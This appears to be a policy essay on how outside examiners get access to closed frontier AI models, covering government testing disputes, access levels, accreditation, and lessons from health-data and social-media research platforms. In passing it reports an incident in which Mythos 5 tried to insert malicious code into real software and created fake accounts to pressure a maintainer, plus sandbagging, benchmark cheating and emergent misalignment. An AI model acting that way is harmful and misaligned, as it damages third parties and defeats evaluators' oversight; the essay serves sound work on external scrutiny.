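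In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting AISI test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official said that the developers were American companies and that the request reflected policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partner countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White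 House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

That is a serious reason when a model can find flaws in the software that runs a country, but it has nothing to do with AISI's competence. A delay can also be as bad as a refusal. Both companies had already released the models on 22 September, before the request became public, so testing after the American review could no longer affect the release decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that the administration dropped the request in October. Developers are again free to give AISI early access, but they are not required to.

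### What the rules ask for

The EU's code of practice asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Access can qualify by matching best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, but the code does not spell out what these standards mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to give them content:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
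|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues matched the access levels to the code's wording using their own interpretation. Under that reading, if best practice is enough, a developer could offer black-box access and very little information and still claim to follow the code. But the code's examples of adequate access include token-level scores, which would normally count as grey-box access.

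Without settling this point, a regulator could require developers to publish the level of access each examiner received. Readers would then know whether a reassuring result came from three days of prompting or a month of studying the model's internals.

Brundage and colleagues have a separate four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the top two unachievable for now.

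The United States also has a framework for testing leading models, but the public cannot read it. The administration finalised it in August 2026 and calls it voluntary. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished. That had not changed by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, but most open-source developers did not get a preview.

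### Applying from outside

By November 2026, organisations could apply for Anthropic's newest restricted model instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Verified security teams in the American public sector can also use the model in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

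Both programmes are for people who want to use the model in their own field, so someone who wants to study the model itself fits neither well. For many questions this hardly matters, because the public Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos, with safeguards added. The two scored similarly on a benchmark of scientific work, with 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. An examiner studying flattery or invented citations can use Fable, but measuring the model's knowledge of pathogens requires Mythos.

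By default, examiners given access to Mythos must also leave any confidential test questions they submit with Anthropic for 30 days. The company keeps data from its Mythos models for that long to monitor for misuse. Some security customers that already had a no-storage agreement with Anthropic can keep it. The company also plans a system that would leave the data on customers' own machines and check it there automatically.

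The subsidised programmes for outside researchers mostly cover public models, and researchers in them can lose their accounts for testing dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours to protect such work. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. A developer might agree not to ban or sue a researcher who tests its safeguards in good faith, and a legislature could make that protection binding.

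Brundage and colleagues would attach two conditions to a safe harbour. Auditors would have to follow established best practices, and the protection must not leave a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm that a test causes. Both conditions are reasonable, but an organisation with a legal department can follow established practices more easily than a doctoral student can. If the conditions demand too much paperwork, the safe harbour will mainly protect people who already have contracts. It would also make it safer to examine models that people can already reach, but would not give anyone access to a restricted one.

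### The case for a small, vetted pool

A strong argument for relying on a few trusted inspectors is that examining a hazardous model creates risks of its own. An examiner who can fine-tune the model or study its safety filters learns how to get past its defences. Charnock and colleagues point out that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked, and that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another. Examiners keep what they have learned even after a developer closes their accounts. The developer has a fair chance of tracing a leak among five examining teams, but very little chance among five hundred.

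A recent accident shows how much skill the work takes. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into other people's software and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI is one of the most experienced examiners in the world, and its precautions still failed. A group with less money and practice would probably have such accidents more often and might not notice them.

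Another advantage of a small pool is clear responsibility, as AISI's response shows. The institute published an incident report, improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and investigated why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic also did its own analysis. If thousands of anonymous users had been running similar tests, the maintainer might never have learned who was behind the fake accounts.

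Limiting the number of examiners also allows deeper access for each. Outside testing takes staff time, because the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work. Suppose a developer can support 12 weeks of outside testing before a release. It can give three teams four weeks each, which the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, or 12 teams one week each. The auditing games suggest that time matters a great deal. AISI's blue team ran out of time before trying the single training example that would have exposed the second sandbagger.

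Similarly, companies in other industries routinely open their books to financial auditors and their networks to penetration testers (security experts who attack a system with its owner's permission) under strict contracts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar profession for AI. They want it to grow quickly, with accreditation and oversight to keep its standards high.

The restriction can also be temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to eventually need access to such capabilities. Limiting access to a small group in the first months gives defenders a head start.

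This case is strongest for the deepest access to the most dangerous models and much weaker for querying a model the public can already use. It also depends on whoever chooses the pool choosing well.

### Developers choosing their own critics

A developer that selects its examiners can leave out the people most likely to embarrass it. It can do this without openly refusing anyone, for example by inviting friendly teams first and then saying its staff have no time for more. Outsiders can rarely tell this from a real shortage of staff time. Access contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

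One remedy is to let a neutral body decide who qualifies. In 2022, Shevlane suggested giving such a body the decisions about access. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with special certificates for particular fields. A non-profit would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They model this non-profit on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Accreditation would prevent a developer from dismissing an accredited critic as unqualified, but the developer could still choose the most lenient accredited auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out favourable auditors. A stricter scheme would let the neutral body assign the examiners.

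Several of the paper's contributors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work. Their experience makes the proposal more credible, but established testers have an interest in entry requirements that they already meet. An accrediting body would need members from outside the profession to keep those requirements from becoming stricter than needed for safety.

When the US government gained influence over the partner lists in 2026, developers lost some of their freedom to pick favourites, but applicants gained no clearer way in. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand from companies for "trusted partner" status and widespread confusion about the programme. A neutral body could create the same confusion, and if it kept its criteria secret, it could favour its friends as easily as a developer can.

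Published criteria would at least let a rejected applicant see which requirement they had failed. They might also help a spy prepare a convincing application, so the body could publish the requirements while keeping its background checks confidential. An appeal would also help if it is quick. If examiners have less than a week with a model before its release, an appeal that takes a month can only help with the next model.

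### Repeat business

An examiner who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. This can influence even an honest report. The examiner might choose the milder of two defensible wordings, or spend the last two days confirming a reassuring result instead of investigating a strange one.

All outside examiners depend on someone else's permission, even those that don't rely on developers' money. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it can't test a closed model unless the developer cooperates. AISI, a government institute, doesn't need developers' fees, yet it lost its early access in September. An unfavorable report could put an examiner's next invitation at risk.

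Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures address money and careers, but not access. To secure their access, examiners would need a term that the developer cannot cut short, such as guaranteed access to its next three models whatever they report about the first.

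A developer can also reward a lenient examiner with better tools. Giving internal and external testers equal access would prevent this. If the developer's own staff tested a helpful-only version for a month, outsiders would get the same version for the same time. Nobody would have to write a list of required tools that soon goes out of date, and a developer that wanted to give outsiders less would have to weaken its own testing too. The rule would be expensive to apply to a large pool of examiners, so it best suits the small pool that developers prefer.

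### Excluding people by country or employer

When a government or developer vets by nationality, it excludes people regardless of their skill or honesty. The clearest example is the June order, which treated ENISA, an agency whose job is to protect Europe's networks, like any other foreign user. The researcher programmes apply a less obvious version of the same rule by turning away applicants from countries where the company doesn't offer its API.

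Supporters of such rules can reply that a foreign examiner may be under pressure from their own government, which no interview will reveal. This argument is fair for hostile states but much weaker for close allies. The exclusions also do diplomatic harm. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that they work against the administration's aim of selling American AI abroad, when other countries increasingly want systems of their own.

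Vetting by employer is a less visible barrier. Anthropic's verification programmes admit organisations, and an organisation with a security department will pass more easily than a researcher who works alone. Truthful AI, which discovered emergent misalignment, was a small nonprofit with an ordinary API account. Its researchers might have struggled to meet requirements written for a bank or a power company.

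Reserved places would help researchers who have no large institution behind them. A neutral body could set aside, say, one place in five for these applicants and choose by lottery among those who meet the security requirements. The host could then vet each researcher and secure the place where they work, so that their employer would matter less. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use for visiting inspectors, such as personnel screening, escorts, guarded reading rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Researchers could then work at a guarded site without their own security department, though they would still need a visa, the fare and several free weeks.

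## What variety is lost among those who are let in?

Even if a neutral body chose the examiners of a hazardous model fairly and reserved places for people from small institutions and many countries, the examiners would all use the same interface, follow the same rules and depend on the same host. Those who arrived with different methods and questions might therefore end up doing much the same work.

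AI developers have let few outsiders study closed models in depth, so they have little experience of how restricting access reduces variety among the people let in. Social scientists, who depend on companies for social media data, have more experience of this, as do medical researchers, who increasingly have to analyse health records on someone else's computers instead of downloading them.

### Methods the interface did not foresee

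Interface designers usually plan for the methods that researchers already use. A researcher with an unusual method may find that a function they need is missing or costs too much. If they give up, the host may never learn of it, because nobody refused them anything.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, has had this problem. Approved researchers used to download copies of most of its data. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform for genetic data, and in July 2024 it made the platform the only source of new data for almost everyone. UK Biobank said that its data were growing quickly, that it wanted more secure control over them, and that it hoped to widen access. In Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024), its deputy chief executive said that researchers in poorer countries could now work with the data exactly as their American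 and British colleagues did.

More than 100 researchers who study brain scans and other medical images signed a statement protesting UK Biobank's changes to data access. They reported that some analyses cost up to ten times as much on UK Biobank's platform as on their own institutions' computers, and that the platform was too limited for imaging work (The Transmitter, *Neuroimaging researchers pen statement protesting UK Biobank data-access changes*). UK Biobank replied that they could apply for extra computing credits or permission to download data, and that it planned to judge these exemptions case by case (The Transmitter, *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists*, 2024). UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* now describes them as rare.

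Neither side appears to have counted the researchers who left or joined because of the platform. The tenfold cost is the protesters' upper figure, and equal access is UK Biobank's stated aim. Both claims can be true, because a shared platform helps researchers without powerful computers but hinders those who have built specialised ones. The number of users could therefore rise while the range of methods shrinks.

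The European trial of remote execution had a smaller version of this problem. Many applicants planned to train sparse autoencoders, but the service had no built-in support for doing this remotely. Heithoff and colleagues report that this sometimes hindered users.

The best remedy is to let examiners run general code instead of choosing from a menu of functions. For methods that this still doesn't allow, a host could set aside money and a few places at a guarded site. It could also publish the requests it couldn't meet, so that others could see which methods were missing.

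### Exploring when someone has to approve the code

OpenSAFELY, a research platform for English medical records, shows that controlled access can work well. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners built it in 2020 to study covid-19. The records stay in the data centres that already hold them. Researchers write their code using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. An early study covered 17 million adults.

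OpenSAFELY logs every run publicly and requires researchers to publish their code, which others can reuse. A scientist with a private copy of the data can try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked, but on OpenSAFELY the other nineteen would appear in the public log. A similar log for AI examinations would show how many prompts or probes an examiner tried before finding a flaw.

But dummy data have the right format without the real patterns, so researchers can use them to find mistakes in their code, though not to make discoveries. The mock models in the enclave pilots have the same limitation. An examiner notices something odd only in the real results, and then needs to run new code to investigate it.

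An investigation quickly becomes slow if people have to approve each new program. In the 2024 enclave rehearsal, writing and approving one small program took almost 27 minutes, with everyone on the same call. At that rate, an investigation with 30 steps would take everyone more than 13 hours. If reviewers took two working days over each step, the investigation would last 60 working days, three times the length that the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations.

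Requiring approval can also influence which questions researchers ask. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with the French video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers received mock data and proposed to test whether the site's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. They submitted their code with an explanation, Dailymotion let it run, and they found no disproportionate amplification. Their proposal was easy to approve because the question was clear and the kind of answer was predictable. Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident, so nobody could have proposed that discovery in this way.

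Beers and Toner point out that in every use of OpenMined's software until then, the system's owner had been able to reject any research question. They want laws that would require companies to accept important projects. One American proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have the National Science Foundation vet projects and would require social media companies to supply the data.

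A host can make exploration easier by setting limits on what code may do instead of approving each program. The examiner could run any code that stays within a limit on outgoing data and cannot reach other users' work, and the host would keep a log for later review. The developer should not see that log immediately. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that examiners need to keep their methods private as well as their test questions, because a developer that knows how a model will be measured can adjust it to do well on that measure. A neutral body could hold the log and publish it after the examination.

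### The 2020 election study

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. Such partnerships are rare, though *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) also mentions smaller ones with Twitter and Reddit. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its other 15 members.

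In one experiment, some users left the platforms for a time. In others, users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm, or saw no reshared posts. The researchers combined these experiments with repeated surveys. In the first four papers, published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, they reported that changing the feed or removing reshared posts did not reduce political polarisation during the election.

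As precautions, the academics accepted no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance, and had the final word on design and interpretation. They also agreed to an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed Wagner about this work, which included more than 500 hours of meetings and 41 interviews. In his *Science* report, "Independence by Permission", Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations.

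Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as fully independent. Wagner and several participants also told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied nearly all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. The word "permission" in Wagner's title refers mostly to limits less obvious than withheld data or interference.

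CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* also notes that Meta's staff ran the analyses on raw user data. The academics could check the code and watch a shared screen, but they never had the data on their own computers. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation and test them on users, but Meta did not allow this. The academics could therefore study the effects of switching off existing features, but not whether a better design was possible.

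The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One team wanted data on who followed whom and understood that Meta had refused to provide it. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

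Meta also influenced the order of the papers. It suggested finishing the experiments first, and its researchers had told Wagner that these would probably show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them, but as a result the first headlines mostly cleared Facebook of blame.

An AI examiner could easily meet the same difficulties. A developer may have a helpful-only model, a set of probes and records of odd behaviour, but outsiders can't request them if they don't know they exist. The developer could give examiners a list of the tools and records its own staff use. Examiners should also set the order of work. An observer like Wagner, whom ordinary contracts don't provide for, could report on refusals that the examiners have promised to keep confidential.

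### Findings that arrive too late

The election study's academics were free to publish, but the first results appeared almost three years after the experiments began. Wagner thought this delay made the findings less likely to lead to major changes on the platforms before the 2024 election. Delay matters even more when a report is meant to inform the release of an AI model.

Meta also wanted to publish a statement about the findings by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought the statement went further than the evidence. A company with a large press office can influence how people understand a report without changing its text.

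Some delay in publishing is reasonable for a hazardous model, because a report that explains a working jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixes the fault. A contract could give the developer a fixed period, such as 30 days, to object to specific passages that reveal trade secrets or dangerous methods, and let a neutral body settle disputes. The examiner could then publish everything else. If examiners also registered each study publicly at the start, readers would notice when a report never appeared.

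A company may influence research without delaying or vetoing anything. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles about social media from leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a connection. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years.

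Industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. This pattern fits the worry that companies draw attention towards users' choices and away from their own products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Companies may instead support researchers who already prefer certain topics, and some topics may require more help from companies.

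A developer's preferred examiners might similarly drift towards comfortable questions without anyone telling them to. Disclosure would make the drift easier to see. To correct it, a neutral body could reserve some access for questions that few other examiners are studying.

A more general remedy is a law like the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms without relying on a company's goodwill. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that Wagner also considered such regulation indispensable. People who took part in the Meta project shared his doubts about using it as a model for other research, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023).

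### Repeating a result after the system has changed

The best-known dispute about the election study is about something that neither Meta nor the academics reported in the paper. Andrew Guess and his colleagues compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one between 24 September and 23 December 2020. The usual feed had a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources. Many people took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation.

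But the usual feed was not constant. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to the feed around the time of the election. A leaked congressional memo explains 12 of them, and Jackson (2024) describes some of those in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. One reduced the spread of posts in proportion to how likely Meta's software rated them to contain hate speech or incitement. Another demoted publishers of low-quality news. Meta later withdrew many of these measures.

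Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate set of Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during roughly the same period. In a rough calculation that sets the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, the usual feed's share was about 59. Undoing a 24% fall would raise the usual feed's share to about 78 and shrink the difference between the feeds from 41% to about 22%.

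This calculation is only an illustration. The two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the experiment started almost six weeks before the election, so the emergency changes affected only part of it. However, a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden some of the changes' effect. The study's researchers stand by their results and note that they had warned against simple interpretations and had written that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

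The researchers had registered their experiment, but Meta was not required to register changes to what they were studying. Outsiders noticed the problem partly because they had another source of data. But Meta supplied that data too, and as of 2024 had not updated it since 2022.

ICPSR announced in *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* that other researchers can now apply to use the study's data in its secure online environment. The lead applicant needs a doctorate or equivalent degree, according to Princeton University. Researchers with access can check the analysis but can't repeat the experiment, because the election is over and that version of the feed is gone. Jackson found no comparable partnership for the 2024 election.

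The developer of a closed AI model can also update it during an examination, or retire it before anyone repeats the work. Bau's memo on NDIF lists automatic updates as an advantage of hosted models, because they let hosts correct newly discovered dangers quickly. But such an update could also remove a flaw before another examiner can confirm it.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, so that people can check whether examiners and customers had the same version without learning how the developer built it. An identifier helps only if someone can verify it, perhaps with signed hashes from an enclave.

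Unlike a social media feed, a model can be preserved exactly if its host keeps the weights. The developer or a neutral archive could keep every released version, along with the software needed to run it, and make old versions available for a few weeks each year. Storing the files is cheap, but running them would take suitable hardware and staff. A doctoral student in 2030 could then repeat an experiment from 2026, provided the archive still existed and accepted the student's application.

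### Modified models that stay with the host

Researchers often learn more by altering a model than by observing it, and then let others study the altered version. They can publish the new weights if the model is open-weight, but a version they fine-tune through an API stays with the host. They can still share the training examples, but others then have to repeat the training, which becomes impossible when the host withdraws its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is doing.

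Hosts could let examiners share altered versions of a model with one another without releasing them. Each version would have its own identifier, and any approved examiner could query it or run code on it. If the change is a small addition to the model, the host might also let the examiner take a copy of it, as NDIF did in its demonstration with Llama. An addition is of little use without the original weights, but one that removed the model's tendency to refuse, for instance, could be dangerous if those weights later leaked.

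The remedy would not help much with research that combines models from different developers. Someone who wanted to merge parts of two closed models, or train a third model on activations from both, would need both developers to cooperate. With open-weight models, people can do this without the developers' cooperation.

### When everyone depends on one host

The imaging researchers who protested in 2024 had also warned that they might be locked out of UK Biobank's data. In April 2026 everyone lost access, after someone offered the volunteers' health data for sale on a Chinese website. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the data came from material UK Biobank had made available to three research institutions.

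UK Biobank closed its platform on 22 April. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, chief executive Collins acknowledged serious consequences for researchers and promised not to charge them for analyses the closure had interrupted. The reopening was to begin in September, more than four months later. According to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers would at first be unable to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, and an automatic system would follow by early 2027.

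The closure also affected people who had not started work, because UK Biobank stopped accepting new projects. It hoped to resume in late 2026. It does not expect to release new data before the first half of 2027, according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that UK Biobank will check researchers and institutions more strictly and punish misuse more firmly.

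The episode shows the risk of copies as well as of shared hosts. UK Biobank could close its platform in a day, but had much less control over files that researchers already held. Moran (2026) reports in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* that in June it set out to recall those files and ask for assurances that researchers had deleted their copies. UK Biobank's own review also called for an end to downloads of individual volunteers' data from the platform, so the platform had not fully prevented them. UK Biobank (2026) apologised for being too slow to police how researchers used the data.

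A single host for AI examination could fail in the same way. After one serious leak, it might have to suspend every examiner, including those testing a model about to go on sale. A second host in another country would let some work continue. The European service based on NDIF's software is a small example of such a host, though so far it offers only open-weight models.

Examiners who use different hosts can still miss the same problems if both hosts run the same software. The American and European services both use NNsight, so an error in it could affect results from both. To look for such errors, researchers could run the same experiment twice on a small open-weight model, once through one of the services and once with different software on their own machine. A host could also occasionally plant a known flaw in a test model and see how many examiners find it.

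### What only a copy allows

Almost every remedy so far depends on the host keeping promises that a person who already has the weights would not need. The host has to fund unusual methods, preserve old versions and respect publication deadlines, even when its budget shrinks or its owners change.

Researchers with a copy of the model can also do work that nobody has approved. This matters because a reviewer may see promising research as pointless, trivial or hostile. With their own copy, researchers can follow up a strange result at any hour, send an altered model to a colleague the same day, and abandon an idea without explaining it to anyone. Critics of a developer can test its model without showing the developer their questions or saying what they are looking for.

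A company also can't retire a model that thousands of people have stored, and no government can cut foreign researchers off from those copies overnight, the way the US government cut them off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. People run their copies on different hardware with different software, so an error in one set-up is likely to show up as a disagreement with another. Much of the research in this field has depended on weights that anyone could download, including NDIF, the auditing games on Llama models and the tests of deep access inside enclaves.

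Bau, who wants controlled access to closed models, accepts much of this argument. He warns that closed models concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies and leave society less prepared for unforeseen problems. Tests that a committee approves in advance mostly cover dangers that people have already imagined.

But a published copy gives everyone the same freedom. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer released its parameters. People used it to produce sexual images of children and fake pornography, and the company had no practical way to stop them. A single misuse of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might do far more harm than years of slower research.

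A developer that keeps a model closed unnecessarily can still publish the weights later, but publication cannot be undone. This is a strong reason for caution about a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability, but a much weaker reason for withholding one that is merely valuable. A developer that calls all its models hazardous can avoid scrutiny of every one.

The reason for caution also weakens as open-weight models catch up. Once similar abilities are freely available, the weights of an old closed model would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but researchers still can't examine them. A developer could then publish the weights of retired models after testing how they behave without safeguards. Researchers would have to wait for the release, but from then on they could check the first examiners' findings at any time.

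### Weaker open models as stand-ins

Until then, researchers can study weaker open-weight models and ask which findings also hold for the closed one. This is already common, and how useful it is depends on the kind of finding.

Methods carry over best from open models to closed ones. A researcher can work out how to train a probe or recover suppressed knowledge on an open model, then give the procedure to the host of a closed one. The host has to train a new probe, because the two models represent information differently. The procedure might still fail on the closed model, but the researcher will at least have fixed the ordinary mistakes beforehand.

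A finding that something *can* happen also generalizes fairly well to other models, especially if it appears in models of several sizes from several developers. Truthful AI found emergent misalignment in open-weight models as well as in GPT-4o, which suggests that the effect is not specific to OpenAI's training. Similarly, if an unlearning method hides knowledge rather than removing it in a range of open models, nobody should trust it in a closed model without testing it there.

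Reassuring results from an open model are weak evidence about a closed one, since the open model may be harmless because it lacks an ability that the closed one has. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o mini could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the larger GPT-4o was safe from emergent misalignment. An examiner who finds no sandbagging in a weak model has learned little about a stronger one that is better at recognising tests.

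Exact rates don't reliably carry over even between closely related models. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark barely reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 but sharply reduced it by Fable 5.2. A stand-in from another developer would probably be a worse guide to a model than that model's previous version.

Researchers can improve their chances by first measuring an effect in a series of increasingly capable open models. If the effect grows steadily, they can predict its size in the closed model and ask the host for one narrow test of that prediction. Most of the exploration then takes place on open weights, where it needs no approval. In the pathogen example, an examiner could compare open models that developers trained with and without papers on the subject, learn to tell real ignorance from concealment, and then apply the same method to the closed model.

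This works only for behaviour that has begun to appear in open models. If an ability appears first in the strongest closed model, researchers have no weaker version to practise on.
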